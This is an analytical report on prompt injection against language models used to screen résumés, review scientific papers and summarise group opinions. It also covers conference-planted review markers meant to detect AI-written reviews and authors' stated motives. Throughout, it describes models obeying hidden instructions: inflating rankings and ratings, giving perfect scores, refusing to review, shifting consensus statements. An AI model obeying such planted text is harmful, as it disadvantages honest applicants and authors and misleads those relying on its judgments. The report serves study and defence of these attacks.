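Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model from OpenAI. All the résumés followed the same template, and every applicant had at least the required five years of experience. In some pools every applicant had exactly five years. In others half of them had ten years, and the researchers treated these as the stronger candidates.

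The researchers then added a sentence to one résumé. It either praised the applicant or instructed the model to favour them, but never mentioned a new skill or qualification. The experiment therefore doesn't cover hidden lists of skills, the most common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ résumés.

Baxi and colleagues measured rank gain and success rate. Rank gain is a résumé's position without the added sentence minus its position with it, so a résumé that moves from seventh to third has a rank gain of four. Success rate is the share of rounds in which the résumé rises by at least one place. Each test of a single manipulated résumé ran for 100 rounds, with the résumés in a new random order each time.

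When all the applicants were equally qualified, the manipulated résumé rose about four places under DeepSeek-V3.2, whichever sentence the researchers used, with a success rate of about 86%. Under GPT-4o-mini it rose between 0.6 and 2.4 places, depending on the sentence. The paper gives a success rate of only 7.4% for the test with the 0.6-place gain. One of these two numbers may be wrong, because each successful résumé would have had to climb almost nine places, from last to first, to produce that average gain.

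A gain of four places is close to the maximum. The average position in a ranking of ten is 5.5, so a model that always ranked the manipulated résumé first would produce an average gain of 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 must have ranked it first in most rounds to come so close to that figure.

### What happens when many applicants cheat

Baxi and colleagues repeated the test with several manipulated résumés in each pool. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick, and neared zero once about 80% did.

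This follows from the arithmetic of rankings. If *k* of the ten applicants add the sentence and the model ranks them all above the rest, they share the first *k* places. Their average position improves from 5.5 to (*k* + 1)/2, a gain of (10 − *k*)/2 places. An applicant who is the only one to add the sentence gains 4.5 places on average, but the average gain falls to 2.5 places when five add it and to one place when eight do. If all ten add it, the average gain is zero, because nobody can rise without someone else falling.

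Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient as manipulation spreads, but this is true only in the sense that cheating no longer helps the applicants who do it. The model may be just as easy to influence. If eight of ten applicants cheat and the model ranks them all at the top, the two honest applicants come ninth and tenth, however good they are. The study did not measure what happened to honest applicants.

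Real hiring also seems to be far from this point. Only about one in 1,400 of the hireEZ résumés contained an instruction to the model. At that rate, an applicant who added one would almost always be the only person in a pool of ten to do so, the situation where the experiment found the largest gains.

### Stronger and weaker candidates

According to Baxi and colleagues, manipulation has less effect on average when candidates differ in quality, although it can occasionally lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Their results support the claim about the average for three of the four combinations of model and added sentence, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2 with an explicit instruction. The table gives the rank gains for both models with that instruction, and the highest gains possible if the model otherwise ranks all stronger candidates above all weaker ones.

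| | All candidates equal | Stronger candidate cheats | Weaker candidate cheats | Average in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible gain | 4.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

DeepSeek's average gain in the mixed pool was 4.2 places, no lower than the 4.1 among equals. The stronger candidates gained only two places because they normally ranked in about the top five. Their average starting place was third, so on average they could rise only two.

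The weaker candidates started around eighth on average. A gain of 6.5 places took them to an average position of about 1.5, above nearly all the applicants with twice their experience. "Occasionally" therefore understates this result. An employer who used the ranking to choose three people for interview would nearly always have included the weaker candidate who cheated.

GPT-4o-mini's results fit the researchers' conclusion better, since its average gain fell from 2.4 places to 1.8. Both models were given the same text and candidates, so a screening product's vulnerability may depend heavily on which model the vendor has chosen. Applicants usually can't find out which model that is.

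### Reviews that were generous to begin with

Experiments on peer review mostly use papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference that publishes rejected submissions and reviewers' scores as well as accepted papers. Researchers can therefore pick papers with known weaknesses and compare a model's ratings with those of human reviewers.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested five of the hidden prompts that Lin had collected from real manuscripts. They put the prompts into two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for reviews, using four different requests based on a survey of researchers. The prompts had no measurable effect on the ratings.

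One reason is that GPT-4o's reviews were already very positive. In a preliminary test, it gave the unaltered versions of the two rejected papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 out of 10. With a hidden prompt, the averages were 8.7 and 8. The reviews still listed weaknesses, despite the instruction not to.

GPT-4o's already high ratings can't be the whole explanation, however, because they could still go higher. Collu and colleagues raised its average rating for 26 rejected papers from 7.9 to 9.0 with one version of their own hidden text and to 9.8 with another. In smaller tests on two papers, ratings from OpenAI's o3 rose from 6.4 to between 8.2 and 9.4, while those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7.2 to between 7.8 and 8.2. The hidden text in the real manuscripts may therefore not have raised GPT-4o's ratings, but that doesn't mean hidden text in general is harmless.

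Collu and colleagues also tested hidden text meant to stop a model from reviewing the paper at all. A high starting score could not obscure the result of this test. GPT-4o never produced a review, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to produce one 35% of the time.

Because models tend to score papers so highly, a high score for a manipulated paper is weak evidence that the hidden instructions worked unless the clean version is scored too. In their paper *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in ten accepted and ten rejected ICLR manuscripts and had ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini review them. Most of the overall ratings from ChatGPT and Gemini fell between 6 and 8, and the most common recommendation was a weak accept.

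The researchers attribute these favourable reviews to the hidden text. They also generated reviews of the clean manuscripts but report scores only for the manipulated ones, so the size of the effect can't be calculated. The ratings are no higher than those GPT-4o gave to unaltered rejected papers. Gharami and colleagues asked for strict reviews, which may have lowered the starting point, but this can't be checked without the clean scores.

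### A small average effect and some large individual ones

In the experiment with the most papers, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. The model's average rating was 6.86 without a hidden instruction and 7.21 with one like those in real manuscripts. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.70.

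That is a gain of 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. The model raised almost the same topics as strengths and weaknesses with and without the instruction. A gain of this size might help a paper just below the line for acceptance, but it would not be enough for a clearly weak one.

The model's ordinary errors were a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues used human ratings of accepted ICLR papers to set a minimum score for acceptance. GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected papers at least that score when they contained no hidden text. A conference that relied on such ratings would reject almost no papers, whether or not authors hid instructions in them.

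The reviewer's request also affected ratings more than the hidden instruction did. When Zhu and colleagues told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, its average rating for the ICLR papers fell by about one point, nearly three times the increase from the hidden instruction. An author can't know what request a reviewer will type, so the same hidden text could reach a model told to be lenient in one review and a model told to be harsh in another.

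Averages can conceal large changes in individual reviews. Zhu and colleagues also hid instructions that demanded either a perfect score or a review with only one weakness. GPT-5-mini complied with each demand in 30% of cases, although it had never given the papers a perfect score without such a demand. The older GPT-4o-mini complied more often, giving a perfect score in 57% of cases and listing a single weakness in 81%.

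Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found a much larger effect. The study covered 1,000 ICLR papers and ten models, and counted how many papers received at least a borderline acceptance. It tested both a favourable and an unfavourable instruction. No author would want the unfavourable one, but it can show an effect even when scores are already near the top. The table gives the results for four of the models.

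| Reviewer | Papers rated acceptable, no added text | With favourable text | With unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Human reviewers | 43% | – | – |

The favourable text seems to have little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model already accepted 94% of papers. The unfavourable text cut acceptance from 94% to 0%, which shows how much the added text controlled the model's decisions.

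Three of the ten models, including the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the table, hardly reacted to either instruction. This is little evidence of resistance, because the same three also failed to follow the legitimate instructions. More than half of their ratings were values that did not exist on the form. Keuper suggests that a model which follows instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate, but an organisation would gain little by choosing a model that misses hidden instructions only because it follows all instructions poorly.

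Both studies tested GPT-5-mini but give very different impressions of it, partly because they used different measures. If many papers are rated just below the line for acceptable, a modest rise in ratings can move a large share of them over it. The set-ups also differed. Zhu and colleagues hid their instructions inside the PDFs and gave the model examples of papers that deserved each score. Keuper converted each paper to plain text and placed the instruction before it, so the main test involved no hidden text. It measured the effect of an instruction that reaches the model, but didn't test how often hidden instructions do.

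Keuper separately checked whether hidden text would reach the model. ChatGPT's web service read it, but Google's Gemini service did not at the time, apparently because it worked from images of the pages. A reviewer who uploaded a manipulated paper to Gemini's website might therefore have received an ordinary review, despite the 100% acceptance rate in the main test.

### The HOP test

The Dutch higher-education news agency HOP gave two chatbots a real preprint containing a hidden prompt, according to Cursor. Perplexity strongly recommended accepting the paper and repeated part of the hidden prompt almost word for word. This repetition is better evidence that the prompt worked than a high score would be, because the chatbot is unlikely to have produced the same phrases by chance.

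ChatGPT at first recognised the preprint as one already flagged for hidden prompts. It called the hidden text an integrity violation and advised acceptance only if the authors removed it. After HOP altered the prompt, ChatGPT recommended a "strong accept" and no longer mentioned any concern. Both chatbots found more weaknesses in a copy without hidden text.

Publicity about the preprint may explain ChatGPT's first answer better than any general ability to detect manipulation, so a reviewer could not count on the same warning for a paper that nobody had flagged. HOP tested only one preprint, so its result can't establish a success rate, but it is consistent with Keuper's figures and with ICML's finding that most models followed the instructions the conference's organisers had hidden in papers.

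### Summaries of public opinion

When a model summarises the views of a group, one person's text can change how the summary represents everyone else. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with opinions from a 2023 experiment in the UK, in which people in groups of about five wrote about public policy questions, including the minimum wage and climate change. Seven small models wrote a consensus statement for each group.

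Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one person's opinion with an instruction to the model and had it write the statement again. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The main measure, the misalignment rate, is the share of cases in which the label changed. The analysis covers about 35,500 pairs of statements, all with an original statement that matched the majority view.

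When the inserted text supported the policy, 79% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of those that had disagreed changed to agreement. When it opposed the policy, 49% of the ambiguous statements and 35% of those that had agreed changed to disagreement. Closely divided groups were therefore the easiest to influence. An earlier version of this research, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, found the same pattern with three models.

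These percentages overstate how often the models obeyed the inserted text, because replacing an opinion also removes a real person's view. In an evenly split group, one person sincerely changing sides would give the other side a majority even without any instruction to the model. A fairer test would compare the manipulated group with one in which the same person had written an ordinary opinion for the other side.

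The tests of defences show the same problem. One of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had a misalignment rate of 57.9% with no defence. Gudiño-Rosero then added a detector that caught more than 99% of the inserted texts and replaced them with a note that an opinion had been deleted. The rate fell only to 47.7%, although the model now rarely received an instruction. Much of the remaining misalignment must have another cause, such as the model struggling to work out what the majority thinks.

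Further changes support this explanation. The rate fell to 41.6% when the model received a structured summary of each opinion, and to 20.2% after additional training to count the views on each side before writing. However, the full set of defences also changed the label of about 15% of statements when nobody had tampered with the opinions.

Nearly all the models were also easier to move towards positions in the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence for parts of the UK. The parties took no part in the experiment. Gudiño-Rosero matched each policy question to their manifestos afterwards, so the result shows which parties would benefit from such attacks but isn't evidence about who would carry them out.

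Cisneros-González and colleagues tested town-hall assistants and found that defences reduced some kinds of attack more than others. Their results for falsified summaries suggest that the defences did not properly track where each piece of text came from.

### How well newer models resist

Most of the models in the peer-review experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since reported much lower success rates for prompt injection. The best recent figures are for Anthropic's Opus 5. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

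The security firm Gray Swan runs a broader test in which an attacker gets up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic models were 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Opus 5 improved on the Mythos 5 result, which Anthropic had recently described as the best yet on this benchmark.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are less reassuring for organisations that process documents from outsiders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat seldom worked, while attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. Résumés and court filings are external content. Both companies have released newer models since these tests.

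Other published attack success rates are higher. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists scores from May 2026 for five models on LivePI, a benchmark for instructions hidden in material that a model processes. Attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 16.6% against Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and between 27% and 30% against GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models, too, are no longer their developers' latest.

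Tests of Opus 4.6 show that an attack's success rate against a model depends on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a computer through a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

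The number of attempts matters because most submitters get very few. An applicant usually sends one résumé to each employer, never learns how the software scored it, and can't adjust the text in response. An attacker who can submit hundreds of support tickets is in a stronger position. Dividing Gray Swan's 2.0% by 15 doesn't give the success rate of a single attempt, because some targets evidently resist every attempt while others fail early. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have worked, but in more than a fifth of the cases none did.

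In a typical agent benchmark, an attack succeeds if the model takes a forbidden action, such as sending data to an outsider. A model that screens submissions produces a judgment instead, and hidden text may shift that judgment without making it obviously wrong. The 0.35-point rise that Zhu and colleagues found could change the decision on a borderline paper, but a test for forbidden actions would not detect it.

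Better resistance to instructions is also unlikely to help much against data injection, because a hidden list of skills contains no command for the model to refuse. The newest models may therefore be much harder to manipulate with hidden instructions but only slightly harder to manipulate with data injection, which is more common.

### From a model's output to a decision

None of the résumé or peer-review experiments used a complete screening or review system. Baxi and colleagues gave the models plain text, so the added sentence could not be lost when software extracted it from a PDF or divided the résumé into fields. They also put all ten résumés into one prompt and asked for a ranking. Ashby's product marks each criterion as met or not met, and PageUp's calculates a score with a formula, so the four-place gain may not carry over to either product.

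The size of the pool would matter as well. In a pool of ten, a candidate who rises from eighth place to second will probably get the recruiter's attention. With several hundred applicants, the software may have to score them separately or in batches, and nobody has published an equivalent experiment on that scale. Real applicants also differ in many ways besides years of experience, and Baxi and colleagues point out that this could weaken or strengthen the effect.

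In peer review, each paper normally has several reviewers, and the ICLR papers in Keuper's study each had three or four reviews. If one reviewer out of four copies a score that hidden text has raised by 1.9 points, the larger effect that Collu and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the paper's average rises by slightly less than half a point. That could decide a close case, but the other reviewers and the conference's organisers might notice that one review is far more enthusiastic than the rest. This protection is weaker if several reviewers use the same chatbot, because the hidden text could affect all their reviews in the same way.

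Wilson and colleagues' study of biased recommendations suggests that human checks could also fail more often than their designers expect. Researchers could test this by giving recruiters a manipulated ranking and seeing whether they correct it or accept it.

An employer could run such an experiment without harming any applicants by using copies of old applications and adding hidden text to some of them. It would also need its own screening software and recruiters who did not know which copies were manipulated. The important result would be how the hidden text changed who was invited to an interview, which none of these studies measured.

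## Conferences that hid instructions to catch AI-written reviews

In early 2026 the organisers of ICML hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. If a reviewer gave a paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would probably contain phrases the organisers had chosen. These review markers helped to enforce a ban on AI. They also tested hidden text under conditions that the laboratory experiments had not covered, because the papers were real, the reviewers picked their own chatbots, and the reviews counted towards decisions on the papers.

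### Two policies for reviewers

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs at all. For 2026 it set two policies. Policy A kept the ban, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish a review they had written. They could upload the paper if the service did not train on it and limited how long it kept it. They could not ask the model to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or write the review.

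Authors could require Policy A for their paper or allow Policy B, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the organisers co-wrote, gives the fullest account of the result. For 29% of main-track papers, authors required Policy A. Among reviewers, 16% preferred A, 34% preferred B and the rest accepted either. In the conference's own statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) write that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both were acceptable. Kim and colleagues mention another 486 reviewers who joined during the reviewing period and had to follow Policy A.

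ICML required authors to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, usually one of themselves, who would review other people's submissions in return. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the AI policy might have every paper they had co-written desk-rejected, meaning rejected on administrative grounds regardless of merit.

### Fourteen billion pairs

The organisers compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they drew two at random and hid an instruction for any LLM to include both in its review. They then searched each review for that paper's two phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

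A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2). A reviewer who happened to use exactly two of the phrases would have a 1 in 14.4 billion chance of using the assigned pair.

Real reviews may well contain more than two of the phrases. A review with eight has 28 pairs of phrases, which raises the chance of an accidental match to about one in 500 million. ICML checked roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. If each contained eight dictionary phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues report the same probability but not the phrase counts behind it, so eight is only an assumption that fits their result.

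The second phrase greatly reduces the number of false matches. With one phrase per paper, the same 53,000 reviews would produce two or three false matches on average, and an innocent reviewer could lose a paper because of each one.

### Controlling false accusations

ICML based its markers on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the paper's four authors, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

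Rao and colleagues reject the simpler method of searching reviews for expressions that LLMs use often and people use rarely. They argue that a rare expression may be one person's habit, and that person would be accused at every conference. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much AI-written text, so old reviews are a poor guide to how human reviewers will write next year.

Choosing the phrase at random avoids both problems. Suppose the organisers pick one phrase at random from a list of *W* phrases, and a human reviewer who doesn't know which one they picked uses *k* phrases from the list. The chance that the reviewer used the chosen phrase is *k*/*W*, whatever the reviewer's style.

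Checking thousands of reviews creates another difficulty, because the small risks of a false accusation add up. Statisticians usually handle this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. One design that Rao and colleagues tested uses invented citations, each a surname and a year, with 109,989 possible combinations, so the chance of an accidental match is about one in 110,000. To keep the risk of any false accusation below 1% across 10,000 reviews, the correction would require a chance of one in a million for each review. No match could meet that standard, so the test would never flag anyone.

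Rao and colleagues instead limit the risk of any false match across the whole collection of reviews. Before looking up which phrase was assigned to which paper, their program counts every appearance of any listed phrase in any review. Each appearance has a 1/*W* chance of being the assigned phrase, so the risk of at least one false match is no more than the number of appearances divided by *W*. With 109,989 citations and a 1% limit, the reviews can contain up to 1,099 appearances in total. If they contain more, the program sets aside the reviews or phrases that contribute most until the total is low enough. This may let some AI-written reviews escape detection, but it keeps the risk of false accusations within the limit.

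The researchers also ran their test on more than 10,000 reviews from earlier ICLR conferences, whose papers had no markers, and it flagged none.

General detectors of AI-written text offer no such guarantee, and ICML did not use them to enforce its policy. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors, including two commercial products, in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. All five misclassified some reviews that people had written and only polished with AI. At a large conference, even a low error rate could produce hundreds of wrongful accusations.

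### The reviews ICML caught

On 18 March 2026 ICML announced that it had found both assigned phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A. That was about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under Policy A. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all of those reviewers' reviews.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had their own papers under consideration. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. An early version of the announcement linked the papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it eight days later.

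Kim and colleagues report that the same check flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, or nearly 1,000. ICML took no action over these. Policy B reviewers were allowed to upload a paper and ask for help with wording, so a marker did not prove that they had let the model write the review.

In total, nearly 1,800 reviews contained the planted phrases. Coincidence can't plausibly explain them, so in almost every case a chatbot must have followed the hidden instructions and the reviewer must have submitted the result without removing the phrases. This is much better evidence about real use than a test in which researchers upload the paper themselves, because it reflects which models reviewers chose and their failure to notice the phrases.

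It also gives a rough idea of how often an author's hidden instruction might reach a model. If each of a paper's four reviewers has a 1.5% chance of pasting in a chatbot's answer, about 6% of papers would get at least one such review. A hidden prompt would still usually fail, but 6% of 24,000 submissions is more than 1,400 papers.

However, the conferences used hidden instructions only to insert harmless phrases. A model that includes an odd phrase when told to might not praise a weak paper when told to, and a reviewer might question a surprisingly high score more readily than a stray phrase. The results therefore show that hidden instructions can affect real reviews, but not how often they change a rating.

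### Why 1% is a minimum

Agarwal and colleagues say that their method may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". It works when a reviewer uploads the marked PDF and copies the model's answer. It misses reviewers who ask the chatbot questions but write the review themselves, and those who paste in only a finished draft for polishing. Anyone who knew about the hidden text could remove it, and the method was public for almost the entire review period.

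Some models also failed to follow the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. If the rate in real use was 80%, the 795 detected reviews would be 80% of about 990 in which a marker could have appeared, or 1.9% of reviews under Policy A. Failures to follow the instruction therefore account for only a small part of what the markers missed.

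Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after the review process had ended, and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The Pangram figures below come from reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a policy.

| Measure | Policy A (no LLMs) | Policy B (limited use) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both marker phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
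| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classified as AI-generated or mixed | 52% | 65% |

The survey figure for Policy A is 15 times the marker rate. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the survey counts reviewers and the marker rate counts reviews, and a reviewer may have used an LLM for only one paper. But the survey excluded everyone ICML had caught, so nearly all the cases it found are in addition to those. Only about 1,300 of ICML's 17,886 reviewers answered, and people who had broken the rule may have been less willing to reply or to admit it.

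Pangram's figure for AI-written reviews is probably too high, given what Saha and colleagues found about polished text. Some reviewers may also have used grammar checkers, which Policy A allowed and which can make text look machine-written. The true share of Policy A reviews that involved an LLM is unknown, but was almost certainly many times 1.5%.

The low marker rate under Policy B also shows that the method detects only some LLM use. More than 90% of those reviewers said they had used an LLM, yet only about 3% of reviews contained the marker phrases. Most reviewers apparently used it for reading and editing, as the policy intended, although 36.5% admitted at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited.

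### What the markers say about quality

A marker shows that a reviewer broke a rule, but the review may still be careful and correct. Agarwal and colleagues say that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

Kim and colleagues' randomised trial at the same conference gives some reason for this caution. The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed Policy B and moved a random tenth of them to Policy A. They accepted 27.0% of the papers they had moved and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews of papers under Policy B were about 7% longer, and the area chairs, who supervise the reviewing, rated them very slightly higher. Length may explain about half of that difference.

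The researchers also compared reviews within 940 papers that each had reviewers randomly assigned to different policies. The scores were again almost identical, and the area chairs rated the two sets of reviews equally.

Both comparisons are between policies, and many reviewers ignored the policy they were given, so neither comparison shows that AI makes no difference to a review. Area chairs may also mistake fluent text for useful criticism. The 795 flagged reviews could have been much worse than average, because the reviewers had left in phrases unrelated to the paper. But there is no sign from the trial that banning LLMs improved the conference's decisions.

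### NeurIPS and its critics

NeurIPS also used markers for its 2026 conference. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers not to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". This allows for the conference's own experiment, in which volunteers review papers with or without an approved AI tool. Reviewers could also use chatbots for background research.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight NeurIPS papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he found a hidden instruction in the first paper, he assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper, according to The Transmitter. He withdrew the objection after finding another in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit.

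His mistake was reasonable, because NeurIPS forbids authors to hide prompts and reviewers had read about authors who did. Some authors say they hid prompts to catch lazy reviewers, and *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports that ICML accepts prompts meant only to detect AI use. The NeurIPS committee said that it replied directly to reviewers who noticed the text and told them not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who lowered a score without contacting the committee would not receive that correction, and Auer thinks other papers may have suffered.

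Auer objects more broadly that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust on which reviewing depends. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may remove some bad reviews but does not address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because their failures are the visible ones. The ICML survey partly supports her. Many reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use said they had too many papers and too little time. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026.

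Shah defends the markers as "viable and feasible", and says researchers gave ICML's action "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he helped invent the method and led its use at ICML. Several people who answered the survey praised the markers, but not everyone was asked whether they approved, and the survey excluded the reviewers the markers had caught.

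The charge of bad faith is weaker against ICML than against a conference that gives its reviewers no choice about using LLMs. ICML let reviewers say in advance that they wanted to use one, and punished only those who had agreed not to. But even honest reviewers had to work from files that the organisers had secretly altered, and Auer's experience shows that this can harm authors who have done nothing wrong.

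The NeurIPS markers were instructions to include ordinary-sounding phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge", and Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own. If every paper had the same phrases, the guarantee that Rao and colleagues prove would not apply, because it depends on a separate random choice for each review. A person who likes to begin reviews with such a phrase could then match the markers repeatedly. Shah said he had shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, so the conference may have had safeguards that Atito could not see. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the markers less effective. NeurIPS appears to have published no figures on how many reviewers it caught.

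### Whether markers will keep working

Some ICML reviewers told Kim and colleagues that the markers were "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around them. Many thought no policy on LLM use could be enforced reliably. They suggested holding reviewers responsible for what they sign, or giving everyone an approved LLM that records how they use it.

Newer models are a particular problem for this method because a marker works only if the reviewer's chatbot follows instructions hidden in a document, which developers are training their models not to do. Rao and colleagues ran their original tests on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ICML ran its own at the beginning of 2026. A chatbot that ignores an author's request for praise may also ignore an organiser's request for a telltale phrase, or warn the reviewer about it. If fewer reviews contain markers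 at future conferences, the reason could equally be that reviewers have stopped using chatbots or that chatbots have become less likely to follow hidden instructions.

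## What submitters say about their motives

Most senders explain hidden text only after somebody has found it. By then they may face a fine or a rejected paper, and an innocent explanation could help their defence a great deal. *Indicacao no 61 2026 Inteligencia Artificial no Poder Judiciario* (2026), a proposal from the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB Nacional, reports that in May 2026 a civil court in São Paulo ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition.

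The hidden text is a useful check on these explanations because the sender wrote or copied it before anyone objected. It shows who would have gained if a model had followed the instructions, and whether the sender could have learned anything from the result. It can't prove what the sender was thinking, but it fits some explanations much better than others.

### The trap for lazy reviewers

The best-known defence comes from a Waseda University professor, who said the hidden prompt in a paper was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Smithsonian magazine reported the remark, citing Nikkei Asia. By the professor's account, the prompt is a trap that affects only reviewers who give the paper to a chatbot.

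Lin replies that a genuine trap would contain a neutral or obviously wrong instruction, such as one to review a different paper. This would expose the reviewer's use of AI without helping the author. Some teachers hide instructions in assignments so that an AI-written essay will mention Frankenstein and a banana. The 18 manuscripts on Lin's list instead contained instructions to praise the paper, recommend accepting it, or do both.

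Praise is also a poor sign that a reviewer used a chatbot. An author who receives an enthusiastic review can't tell whether a chatbot obeyed the prompt or a person liked the paper, and has little reason to find out. Three of the papers listed minor weaknesses for the review to mention, which would have made it look more like a person's work, whereas someone who wanted to expose a reviewer would want the review to stand out. A request for praise can still expose a reviewer by accident, as when Perplexity repeated part of a hidden prompt in the HOP test, but an author couldn't rely on that.

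Jonathan Lorraine wrote the social media post that may have started the trend. Smithsonian magazine places him among those who seem to regard hidden messages as a way to catch reviewers. But he proposed the hidden guidance as a remedy for harsh reviews, which amounts to advice on getting kinder ones.

Lin's reply is convincing for these 18 papers, but it doesn't apply to every hidden prompt in a manuscript. Murray found a preprint with a prompt that asked for a telltale phrase. That prompt is the kind of trap Lin describes, because the authors could gain nothing from it except the knowledge that a reviewer had used AI.

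The reply also leaves open what each author intended. Lin says that motives probably ranged from naive copying to calculated manipulation. To avoid assuming malice, Lin calls the practice "questionable research", a category for conduct less serious than fraud. Someone who pasted in a stock sentence might sincerely have thought of it as a trap without working out how it would catch anyone. Not every author used this defence; the KAIST professor could have, but called the prompt inappropriate.

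Explaining a hidden instruction as a trap for rule-breakers also assumes that the reviewer's use of AI breaks a rule. According to Lin, in July 2025 Elsevier banned AI in peer review, but Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. A reviewer for a journal with the more permissive policy might upload a paper legitimately, and a hidden instruction to praise it would still distort the result.

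### Payback for an AI-written review

An anonymous computer scientist gave a fuller defence to the American Philosophical Association's blog. A conference had desk-rejected one of the author's papers for scientific misconduct after finding a hidden prompt in the PDF sent for review. The author had taken the idea from a post on X and had not realised the prompt would be a problem.

The author called the hidden prompt "a small payback" for the peer review of an earlier paper. Two of that paper's reviewers leaned towards acceptance, but a third recommended rejection in a review that the author believed, "with relatively high confidence", was written entirely by an LLM. That reviewer didn't answer follow-up questions, and the editors didn't assign a replacement.

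Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, once received a peer review that still contained a chatbot's offer of a "revised version of your review". His first reaction to the hidden prompts was that they were brilliant, because reviewers who use AI aren't playing fair either. He pointed out that a negative review from a chatbot can damage a researcher's career.

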